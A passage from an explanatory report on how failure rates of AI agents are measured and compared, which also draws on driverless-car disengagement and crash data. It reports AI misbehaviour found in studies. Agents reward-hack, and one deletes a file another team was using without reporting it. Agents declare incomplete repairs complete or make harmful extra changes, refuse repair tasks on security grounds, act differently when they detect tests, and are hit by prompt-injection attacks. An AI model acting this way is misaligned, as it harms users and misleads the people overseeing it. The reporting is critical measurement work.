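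Epidemiologists call the correction mentioned in the first section *nowcasting*. In its simplest form, the maker divides the number of failures reported so far by the share of reports that usually arrive by that point. If 60% of reports normally arrive within two weeks of the end of the month, and the maker has received 12 by then, it should expect about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 in total. The rate becomes 0.5 per 1,000, with an interval of 0.26 to 0.87. The interval doesn't include uncertainty about the 60%.

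Nowcasting goes wrong if reporting speeds up or slows down. If the maker adds a complaint button to the order page, more reports will arrive in the first two weeks, and still assuming the old 60% will make the estimate too high. When comparing releases, it is simpler to count only failures that users reported within 30 days of the task, and to wait until every task is at least 30 days old.

Some incidents go unreported. If the maker learns of half of its agent's wrong purchases, the true rate is about 0.6 per 1,000 instead of 0.3. If it learns of a tenth, the true rate is about 3 per 1,000. Both rates fall outside the interval of 0.16 to 0.52, which accounts only for chance. Including more tasks would narrow the interval but would not correct for the missing reports.

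The best remedy is to estimate the share of failures found, using the audit described in the section on recording failures. Without an audit, the maker can test how much its conclusion depends on the missing reports. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, suggests repeating a calculation with the number of observed cases multiplied by up to 10. Multiplying by 10 would raise a rate of 0.3 wrong purchases per 1,000 tasks to 3. A shop that would accept an agent with the lower rate but not the higher one needs an audit before it can decide.

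According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises drug companies not to use rates based on voluntary reports when stating how common a side effect is. For a side effect that appeared only after the drug went on sale, companies apply the rule of three to the patients in their trials. This can make the side effect look more common than it is. If none of 3,000 trial patients had it, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, even if the true rate is 1 in a million.

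Missing reports distort a comparison of two releases less than they distort a single rate, because the ratio of the two rates is still correct if the maker finds the same share of each release's failures. The maker therefore shouldn't change its classifier or complaint form between the two measurement periods.

### Mild and severe failures

Suppose 11 of the old release's 12 wrong purchases cost the user less than $50 and one cost more than $500. Of the new release's 6, 3 cost less than $50 and 3 cost more than $500. The total has halved, but the number of wrong purchases over $500 has tripled.

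A maker might combine cheap and expensive mistakes into one score by giving each expensive mistake a greater weight. If an expensive mistake counts as three cheap ones, the old release scores 14 and the new one 12, so the new one looks better. At a weight of five, the scores are 16 and 18, and the old one looks better. The ranking changes at a weight of four, and the maker can't determine the right weight from the data. An insurer could weight each mistake by the dollars lost, but a user with a small bank balance might reasonably give more weight to large losses.

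Showing the counts separately lets readers choose their own weights and see how little the maker knows about severe failures. The interval for one severe failure runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, and for three from 0.6 to 8.8, so the increase from one to three could easily be chance. A weighted total hides this uncertainty, even though one failure with a weight of five adds as much variance as a cluster of five ordinary ones.

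A severity level with no failures still belongs in the results, because a weighted total would count its rate as zero when the true rate could be higher. For example, if nobody fell ill because of a wrong purchase in 40,000 tasks, the rate of illness could still be as high as 1 in 13,000.

*ANI-Gamut* also records damage separately from success. Its four labels are clean success, dangerous success, clean failure and destructive failure. An agent that sets up a new network service but breaks an old one gets the label "dangerous success". If the test recorded only whether the new service worked, this result would count as a success.

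### Separating growth in use from change in harm

Many organisations want to know whether harm from AI is getting worse but don't have the AI makers' logs. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) proposes a method for them. The method estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, then checks which has grown faster.

The analyst starts with a precise question that specifies the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For the shopping agent, the question could be "How many tasks (subject) in which the agent could pay (opportunity) ended in a wrong purchase (risk event) each quarter (timeframe)?" The subject and opportunity define the exposure, and the risk event defines the harm. The answer belongs to one of five categories.

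| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring, in case the safeguards stop working |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people who are still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Keep whatever measures helped |
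| Unclassifiable | Unclear or flat in at least one column | Unclear or flat in at least one column | Collect better data |

The framework ranks evidence in four tiers. The best is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports. Next comes an estimate that combines several proxies, and then a range from experts. The fourth tier is no estimate, which the analyst should choose if the experts can't agree or their range covers more than a factor of 100. The overall confidence is that of the weaker of the two estimates, harm and exposure.

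The analyst also gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true value is probably between half and twice the estimate. A computer then draws thousands of possible values for harm and exposure in each period and counts how often each trajectory results. Changes of less than about 5% count as flat. If the direction of a trend varies across the draws, the method moves some of the weight to "unclassifiable".

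The framework's clearest example is driverless cars in the United States. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.4. Under the framework, this result is mitigating, with a weight of 91%.

The crash counts come from compulsory reports, but the 2025 mileage is much less certain because it is estimated from the mileage of Waymo, the largest operator, and an assumption about Waymo's share of all driverless miles. The estimate uses the average of two figures for that share, 49% and 68%. Using only the higher share would give a 2025 rate of about 7.5 crashes per million miles, and using only the lower one would give about 4.4. Both are below 9.4, so the rate falls with either share.

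A second example, on chatbots' responses to users who mention suicide or self-harm, is also classified as mitigating, but with a weight of only 59%. Its estimates come mostly from applying OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. Cyberattacks on large financial companies and deepfake investment scams can't be classified, partly because nobody records failed attempts. Outsiders would also lack records of failed prompt injections against shopping agents.

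A maker can apply the method to its own logs. Suppose its agent makes 12 wrong purchases in 40,000 tasks one quarter and 18 in 90,000 the next. The failure rate falls from 0.3 to 0.2 per 1,000 tasks while use more than doubles, which looks like the "mitigating" category. The maker knows the exposure (the number of tasks) exactly, and the Poisson model gives uncertainty factors of about 1.8 and 1.6 for the two failure counts. With these inputs, the framework's formula assigns weights of about 63% to "mitigating", 28% to "unclassifiable" and 8% to "escalating". The maker has some evidence of improvement, but not enough to claim it publicly.

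Outsiders have to choose most of their uncertainty factors by judgement, so a figure like 91% is less precise than it looks. The categories also leave out the scale of the harm, so a trajectory can be classed as mitigating while the number of victims rises every year, as the crash counts show. The method compares totals for two periods, so it can miss a sharp rise that reversed before the second period ended.

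A failure rate may fall because safeguards have improved or because users have switched to easier tasks. The maker can check for the second cause by standardising the rate to a fixed mix of tasks.

### What to publish with the rate

A reader needs at least the following to check a published rate or compare it with another. The examples use the shopping agent's first month.

| What to state | Example |
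|---|---|
| Counting rule | Any final purchase of an item the user didn't ask for or approve |
| Period and version | 1–31 March, one release, no change of model |
| Cut-off for reports | Failures reported by 30 April |
| Failures and exposure | 12 wrong purchases in 40,000 tasks |
| Rate and interval | 0.3 per 1,000 tasks, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.76, adjusted for clusters |
| Clusters | One bug caused 5 of the 12 |
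| Severity | 11 losses under $50, one over $500, no known harm to health |
| Mix of tasks | Groceries: 3 failures in 30,000. Travel: 9 in 10,000 |
| Share of failures found | About half, according to a random audit, so the true rate is probably near 0.6 per 1,000 |

If the maker has room for only one line, it should give the two counts. A reader can calculate the rate and a basic interval from 12 and 40,000 but can't recover either count from "0.3 per 1,000".

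## Judging published failure rates

Published failure rates for AI agents range from under 1% to over 90%. Much of the spread comes from what people counted as a failure, what they divided the count by, and whether the agents were doing real work or taking a test. Knowing who measured a rate and what they sell also helps in judging it.

### The claim that 70–95% of agents fail

Fiddler AI's *AI Agent Failure Rate* puts agents' failure rate between 70% and 95% "in production environments", meaning in real use by a company's staff or customers. Fiddler AI sells software for monitoring agents, so it benefits if companies believe this figure. The figure could still be true, but Fiddler AI's interest in it is a reason to check the evidence.

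The page bases the claim on three figures. The first comes from WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on websites. The best agent built on GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks, so it failed 85.59%. The second comes from Carnegie Mellon University researchers, who found that agents failed roughly 70% of common office tasks. The third comes from an MIT report, which found that 95% of generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit and loss.

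The WebArena and Carnegie Mellon figures are test scores, and the MIT figure counts pilots at real companies that didn't pay off, so none of them is a failure rate for agents in production. A generative AI pilot needn't involve an agent. Even if it did, and the agent handled every refund correctly, the pilot could still count as a failure because it saved too little money to show up in the accounts.

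The WebArena score is also old. It comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and the agents people use now run on much newer models. People who tried the same tasks failed about 22% of them, which suggests that some tasks were unclear or hard for anyone.

Fiddler AI gives another estimate, without naming a source, that 88% of company agents that work in demonstrations fail when deployed. This figure counts agents rather than tasks, so we can't tell from it how many tasks the other 12% get wrong.

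The page also reports that agents' success falls from 60% on a single run to 25% over eight consecutive runs. If each run had an independent 60% chance of success, all eight would succeed only 1.7% of the time (0.6⁸). The 25% result therefore suggests that agents succeed reliably at some tasks and fail repeatedly at others. For someone who orders the same groceries every week, whether agents are reliable at that task matters more than their average success rate.

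### Cheating in Gray Swan's tests

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched a public tracker on 1 December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 tests measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent takes a shortcut that earns credit without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

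The cheating test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 25 scenarios, and the agent attempts each variant of a scenario five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Among 20 models, scores ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

An agent can score low on cheating and still fail its users often, because the score doesn't count cases where the agent tries honestly, gets nowhere and admits it.

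Models with the same average can also behave very differently. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of the runs in each. The first would be safe for most work but useless for one kind of job. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models near the top mean little.

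News reports can accidentally change the unit of a failure rate. Faisal writes that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of scenarios, but the score is an average over runs. A model that cheated in one of five runs of every scenario would score 20%, even though it cheated in every scenario.

A similar slip affects a figure from Gray Swan's test of prompt injection. Faisal reports that attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL "in 94.3% of 15 attempts", which can't be right, because 94.3% of 15 isn't a whole number. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), 94.3% is the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks works. If all the attacks were equally good and independent, each would have about a 17% chance:

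1 − (1 − 0.17)¹⁵ ≈ 0.94

Both numbers are for the same model. The higher one is more relevant to a user whose agent reads hundreds of web pages, if many of them contain attacks.

Models also rank differently depending on the kind of failure. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5% for cheating, much worse than the best models, but two of them resisted prompt injection best, with a chance of about 2.5% or less that at least one of the 15 attacks worked.

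Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its scores at least come from someone other than the model's developer, and it tests every model on the same scenarios.

Other organisations count cheating differently. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI rates of 7.8% to 14.1%, based on 475 runs per model. An AI monitor checked these cybersecurity tests for attempts at cheating, whether or not they worked. AISI treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts. NIST, the American standards agency, likewise describes its cheating counts as what its tool detected, not as an absolute claim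 about any model. The difference between 0.8% and 7.8% therefore doesn't show that one laboratory's models cheat ten times as often as another's.

### Freelance projects, traps and broken software

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported 41.3% for that model at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

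The best agent's score of 41.3% means a failure rate of 58.7% if failure is defined as doing worse than the professional. But some clients would be happy with slightly worse work for a fraction of the price, and the index doesn't count those projects as successes. The rate is also per project, and a project can contain many steps, so one bad step may spoil the whole project.

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) reports a much larger count. In tests of healthcare and finance agents over 10,000 turns, it found 4,179 defects, a rate of 41.79%. Every turn belonged to a session designed to trap the agent, for example into misusing a tool or inventing a fact. Bousetouane warns that the results aren't expected failure rates in production. He works for ProofAgent.ai, which makes the testing software, and a small language model did most of the scoring.

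The overall rate depends heavily on which agents the test included. It used three of Meta's Llama models, all older than the leading models of 2026. Each model ran in two set-ups, one with weak instructions and few safeguards, and the other with clearer instructions, better-described tools and more safeguards.

| Model | Defects with the weak set-up | Defects with the fuller set-up |
|---|---|---|
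| Llama 3, 8B | 98.44% | 52.13% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 49.79% | 0.54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.98% | 0.84% |

The 41.79% figure is the average of these six cells, which had almost equal numbers of turns. No agent in the study had a rate close to it. If Bousetouane had tested only the two larger models with the fuller set-up, the result would have been 23 defects in 3,333 turns, or 0.7%. The difference between the columns is therefore the most useful finding. For the two larger models, the fuller set-up removed about 98% of the defects without any change to the models.

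*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repairing broken software. Each agent had an hour to fix faults planted in running copies of working applications. Across 20 tasks, agents failed 1,948 of 3,000 trials, or 65%. This total includes cheaper models and low reasoning settings. The best combination of model and setting failed 35.7% of its trials.

Incident-Arena counts a trial as a success only if the application runs properly under continuing traffic, the repair lasts, and the agent changes nothing outside the task's permitted scope. In 672 of the failed trials, the agent had carried out every step of the reference repair. In about half of these, the only failure was that the service hadn't recovered, often because the agent declared the job finished too early. Nearly all the others failed a safety check, for example because the agent made the right change and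 then a harmful one. A trial also counts as a failure if the agent still refuses the task on security grounds after three retries.

A test that checked only whether the agent had made the right changes would have passed those 672 trials, and one that relied on the agent's own report would have passed even more. In 595 trials on tasks with several faults, the agent made only part of the repair, and in 549 of those it declared the repair complete.

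### Why the figures can't be ranked

Claude Opus 5.5 appears in three of these tests, and its highest failure rate is about 19 times its lowest. It cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, failed 46% of Incident-Arena's trials on average across its reasoning settings, and fell short of the professional in about 79% of the Remote Labor Index's projects.

| Source | What counts as a failure | Divided by | Who did the work |
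|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler AI | Failed tasks in two cases, unprofitable pilots in the third | Tasks or pilots | A company that sells agent monitoring |
| Gray Swan | The agent cheated | Runs, averaged over 25 scenarios | A company that sells private evaluations |
| Remote Labor Index | The work was worse than a professional's | Freelance projects | Anthropic reported its own model's score |
| Bousetouane | A defect in response to a trap | Turns | An employee of the test's maker |
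| Fu and colleagues | No lasting repair, or an unsafe one | Attempts of up to an hour | A team from companies and universities |

Ranking agents by scores from different tests is misleading. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of freelance projects, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. But comparing the GPT-4 agent's failure rate of about 86% on WebArena with Opus 5.5's rate of about 79% on the Remote Labor Index would make it look as if agents had barely improved since 2023.

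Published failure rates are high partly because test designers look for tasks that current agents can't do. Fu and colleagues' tasks target known weaknesses of the leading models, because a test that every agent passes can't show which agent is better. As agents improve, designers replace easy tests with harder ones, so failure rates in newly published tests can stay high indefinitely.

A human score on the same tasks helps show how hard they are. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a test of database repairs in which human administrators safely fixed 93.4% of the problems and the best automated system fixed 17.9%. That system's 82% failure rate reflects a real gap between agents and people. On WebArena, by contrast, some failures may come from flaws in the test.

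Comparisons within one test are much safer, because every agent gets the same tasks and the same scoring. But each result applies to a particular combination of model, agent program and settings. Fu and colleagues mostly ran each company's models in that company's own coding agent, so they can't tell how much of a difference comes from the model. They also ran only three trials per task at each setting, so they can't confidently say whether GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5 performs better.

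### Why a test rate isn't a field rate

A *field rate* is a failure rate in everyday use. It depends on how often each kind of situation arises as well as on how the agent handles it:

field rate = sum over all situations of (share of use × failure rate in that situation)

A test can measure the second factor for the situations it includes, but not the first, because the tester decides how often each situation comes up.

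The 70B Llama model with the weak set-up failed on about half of Bousetouane's trap turns. Suppose it also failed on half of the turns in real use that resembled traps. If one turn in 1,000 resembled a trap, traps would cause about 0.5 failures per 1,000 turns. If one turn in 20 did, they would cause about 25. Failures on ordinary turns would add to these figures, but a test made entirely of traps can't measure them.

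Testers also need to check for several reasons the field rate could be higher than the test rate. In guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI lists effects that can invalidate a result. An agent may find the answers online, have seen them in training, or exploit a flaw in the scoring. All of these make the measured failure rate too low. Wang, Pradel and Liu found that 7.8% of the solutions to SWE-bench, a well-known coding test, counted as correct although they failed the original developers' checks.

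Other problems make the measured rate too high. Some tasks are impossible, and others have scoring that depends on a detail the instructions leave out. An agent may also refuse a test that looks like a cyberattack, even though it would have done the same job for a real company that explained it more clearly.

Agents may behave differently if they detect a test. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often tell an evaluation from ordinary use. Fu and colleagues therefore removed clues from their instructions, such as formatting and phrasing that looked AI-written. If an agent is more careful during tests, its measured failure rate will be too low, and testers can't easily tell by how much.

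Most tests leave out the user's role as well. Real users catch some mistakes before they cause harm, but they also give vague instructions and approve things without reading them.

Tests are still useful for comparing releases on the same tasks and for measuring failures too dangerous to wait for in real use. A maker could check whether a test predicts the field rate by applying the same counting rule to the test and to logs of real use over several releases. If the test rate halves and the field rate doesn't change, the test is measuring something that users seldom encounter.

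### Field rates for consumer agents

As of early December 2026, no maker of a consumer shopping, browsing or assistant agent appears to have published a failure rate from everyday use. OpenAI's LifeVal tests the right kinds of task but doesn't measure failures in everyday use.

The closest figure to a field rate comes from coding. Tang and colleagues counted 16,118 objections in 20,574 sessions, or about 8 for every 10 sessions, though one bad session can contain several. Unlike most published figures, this rate takes its numerator and denominator from the same sessions. But it includes only the problems that programmers mentioned, and a programmer checking code is likely to catch more mistakes than a shopper glancing at a cart.

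OpenAI has reported about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of internal coding runs. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests, so the figure isn't a failure rate for customers' agents.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 unverified reports from users of agents. It doesn't include how much the agents were used, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it.

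A journalist or regulator who wants to know how often Muse or Dots buys the wrong thing would need to ask Meta or OpenAI for the number of wrong purchases and the total number of purchases over the same period. A test score can't replace these figures because it doesn't measure how often the agent makes mistakes in actual purchases.

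## Comparing agent failures with driverless-car disengagements

From 2014 until 2026, companies that tested driverless cars on California's public roads had to report every *disengagement*, meaning each time a person or the software switched off a car's autonomous mode because of a technical failure or for safety. The companies also reported how far the cars had driven, so anyone could calculate a rate. No maker of a consumer agent appears to publish anything similar. Despite its appeal as a model for agents, California's system had serious faults, and the state replaced it in April 2026.

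### What the testers reported

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and *deployment*, which covers commercial service. Holders of either testing permit filed a disengagement report each year. By June 2026, 36 companies could test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six had received a permit to test without one.

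According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement happened in a car with a test driver when the autonomous technology failed, or when safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. In a car without a driver, it happened when the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required someone to deactivate the technology.

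The usual way to turn these reports into a score was

miles per disengagement = miles in autonomous mode ÷ disengagements

A company that drove 100,000 miles with 20 disengagements would score 5,000 miles per disengagement. This is the inverse of its failure rate, 0.2 disengagements per 1,000 miles.

Measuring miles per disengagement instead of disengagements per mile makes small differences look large when disengagements are rare. If a company cut its disengagements over 100,000 miles from 20 to 10, its score would rise by 5,000 miles. If it later went from 2 to 1 over the same distance, its score would rise by 50,000 miles, although it avoided only one disengagement and may just have been lucky. With no disengagements, the score is undefined.

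In the last full year of reports, from 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025, companies drove more than 9 million test miles, including 4.192 million without a driver. The California DMV, which announced the figures in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

### Why the score couldn't rank companies

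The first problem was that disengagement counts depended on the test driver's discretion. If a cyclist wobbles ahead of the car, a cautious driver takes over at once, while a more relaxed one waits and sees the car slow down by itself. Only the cautious driver has a disengagement to report, even though both cars run the same software.

Disengagements also varied widely in how dangerous they were. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Federal investigators found that a rounding error had shut down the automated driving system less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. Both that shutdown and a driver taking over because of a wobbling cyclist fit the definition of a disengagement.

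Companies could choose where to test, so one that used easy roads could report a lower disengagement rate than a competitor with better software. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that developers used different vehicles, routes, environments and testing strategies, so the rate reflected the conditions as well as the car. Location can make a large difference for human drivers too. They have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix, according to estimates that the driverless-taxi company Waymo uses as a benchmark.

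The reports also left out testing in simulation, on private roads and in other states. A company could therefore fix its cars' worst problems elsewhere before driving the cars on California's public roads.

Publishing miles per disengagement gave companies a reason to avoid disengagements. A company could raise its score by telling its drivers to wait a little longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. This might not break a rule, since the definition of a disengagement depended on what safety required at that moment. The incentive alone does not show that any company did this.

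Finally, the disengagement reports didn't cover commercial service, so Waymo's cars dropped out of them as they moved from testing to carrying paying passengers, even though far more people were now exposed to their driving. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, an average of about 22 million a year. All companies together drove about 9 million test miles in the last reporting year.

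### What California collects instead

The California DMV announced the replacement on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The new rules require five main kinds of data.

| Data | What companies report | Which driving it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilisations | A car stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue by itself, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely | Driverless tests and deployment |
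| Hard braking | The car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, while braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more | Tests only |
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Tests with a driver, and deployment |
| Crashes | The same information that companies give the federal government | Tests and deployment |
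| Miles travelled | Total miles in autonomous mode | Tests and deployment |

The hard-braking rule involves no judgement by a driver, because the car's instruments can measure the braking. A loss of 3 metres per second is about 7 mph, and a car braking just above the threshold loses that much speed in 0.6 seconds. The report must also state what kind of object the car was braking for, and one option is "no recognized object". But the rule doesn't cover hard braking on slower streets, where a car is more likely to meet pedestrians.

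Takeovers by test drivers still count, but only when the driver is responding to a malfunction, which includes degraded performance. Under the California DMV's testing rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company can't omit a system failure just because a simulation predicts that no crash would have followed. A company with no failures in a month has to report that too, so the DMV can distinguish a zero from a missing report.

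Most of the new reports are monthly, and the duty to file them begins 120 days after the rules take effect. If the rules took effect on 28 April 2026, the duty began in late August. The figures for 2025 and 2027 will therefore count different kinds of events.

Reports of immobilisations fill a gap, because the DMV had previously learned of these stops only from the news and social media. San Francisco's transport authority warned in 2023 that the emergency calls it knew of probably covered only a fraction of unplanned stops, because most reported stops happened late at night, when few people were around to notice, and many witnesses wouldn't think of calling 911.

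During a power cut in the city on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Even under the new rules, not all 1,593 stops would count as immobilisations, because a car that eventually drives on by itself doesn't meet the definition. Counting the stops separately would also hide that a single event caused them.

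### Crashes per mile

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. They reported 927 such crashes in the year before the Assembly's June 2026 hearing. Between 2021 and the hearing, they reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths.

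NHTSA doesn't require companies to report their miles, so these counts can't give a rate. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, used that mileage to compare Waymo with human drivers in four cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how much cleaning the federal reports needed before this comparison.

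The researchers removed duplicates, crashes with the automation switched off, and events that weren't crashes. That left 736 crashes across all companies between 2021 and 2024. They then asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, since human crash rates come mostly from police reports. Only 22% passed this test. Comparing all 736 with the police figures would have made driverless cars look more than four times as dangerous as comparing only that 22%.

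Of the crashes that passed, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. A Poisson interval for 64 crashes puts Waymo's rate between about 1.0 and 1.6, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

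Waymo's own figures are more recent and cover 220.6 million driverless miles up to March 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% lower |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% lower |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It builds the human benchmark from police reports and traffic data for the areas where it operates, then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the benchmark for injury crashes, because people don't report an estimated 32% of them to the police. If Waymo did this by dividing by 0.68, removing the adjustment would lower the benchmark from 3.91 to about 2.7, and Waymo's rate would still be 73% below it.

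Waymo has an interest in these results, and IIHS had to rely on the company for the mileage. But IIHS classified the crashes itself and also found a large difference. The serious-injury figure is the least certain because it is based on about three crashes, where the benchmark predicts 50. Even so, the top of the Poisson interval for three crashes is 0.04 per million miles, below the benchmark rate of 0.23.

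The benchmark excludes freeways, but in November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Under the state's rules, the term means a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep operating before an investigation can finish. A low crash rate on city streets is weak evidence about safety in freeway construction zones, so it doesn't contradict the DMV's judgement.

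Which miles to count depends on the risk being measured. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car can still hit a cyclist, so a rate of harm to everyone on the road should include all miles. A rate of risk per taxi ride should leave out crashes in empty cars and divide the remaining crashes by the number of rides.

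### Why companies count events milder than a death

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but they are too rare to show quickly whether a car is safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below that of American drivers. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the answer is

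3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo's fleet had driven about 270 million miles by September 2026, according to Waymo (2026). That took years of commercial service. The calculation assumes no deaths, and a fleet with one death would need about 435 million miles.

A regulator that has to decide whether to allow a new car can't wait that long, so milder and more frequent events such as disengagements and hard braking are attractive. These events are useful only if they are related to the harm, and there is some evidence that hard braking is. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the driverless-car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. NHTSA also investigated Cruise, another driverless-taxi company, after complaints that its cars braked hard inappropriately and other vehicles ran into them. Cruise recalled its software to fix the problem.

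Makers of AI agents face the same trade-off. An agent's most serious mistakes, such as ordering food that puts an allergic child in hospital, should be very rare, but its users correct it every day.

### Interruptions of AI agents

The closest equivalent to a disengagement for an AI agent is an intervention, in which a person stops, corrects or takes over from the agent. Anthropic measured one type of intervention, interruptions by users, in its coding agent Claude Code. New users, with around 10 sessions of experience, interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

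By analogy with miles per disengagement, we could calculate

turns per interruption = turns ÷ interruptions

Claude Code would score 20 with new users and about 11 with experienced users. If the score measured safety, the agent would have become almost twice as dangerous once people learned to use it.

A more likely explanation is that experienced users supervise the agent differently. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Users who let the agent run have to interrupt it when it goes wrong, which those who check each action in advance seldom need to do. If new users catch mistakes by refusing actions, those catches are not included in a count of interruptions.

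Anthropic suggests two other explanations. Experienced users may have a better sense of when to step in, and they may give the agent harder tasks. None of the three requires the agent to behave worse.

Many interruptions also have nothing to do with a failure. In 7% of cases, the user wanted to do the next step personally, such as testing the code. The score therefore depends heavily on whether it counts every interruption, only the 32% that supplied missing context or corrections, or those plus the 17% where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic doesn't report whether new and experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, but the table assumes they do.

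| Interruptions counted | Turns per interruption, new users | Turns per interruption, experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 20 | 11 |
| Missing context, corrections, or a slow or excessive agent | 41 | 23 |
| Missing context or corrections only | 63 | 35 |

The same agent can score anywhere from 11 to 63, depending on what is counted. Even the narrowest count includes cases where users added information they had forgotten to give, which isn't the agent's failure.

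Like any rate per turn, the score also improves when an agent asks more questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. Counting the agent's own stops as interventions would instead penalise an agent for asking before it spends money. A fast agent may also finish the wrong purchase before anyone can press stop, in which case no interruption is counted.

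The people who intervene also differ. California required test drivers to have training, at least three years' driving experience and a nearly clean record, and their job was to watch the road. A consumer agent's user may not be watching at all. Muse keeps working after its user closes the app, so its turns per interruption could be very high simply because nobody is there to interrupt it.

Two hypothetical shopping agents each complete 10,000 turns and make the same number of purchases. Users watch the first closely, interrupt it 900 times and end up with 5 wrong purchases. The second works in the background, and its users interrupt it 100 times and end up with 20 wrong purchases. The second agent scores better on turns per interruption, with 100 against about 11 for the first, but a user who wants fewer wrong purchases is better off with the first if they are willing to watch it.

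### Agent versions of California's new measures

California's replacement measures are a better model for agents than disengagements, because most of the new measures describe an event that software can detect. The table lists a possible agent equivalent for each. These pairings are original suggestions that don't come from California's rules or the studies discussed here, and they need testing before anyone relies on them.

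| Measure for cars | Suggested measure for agents | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
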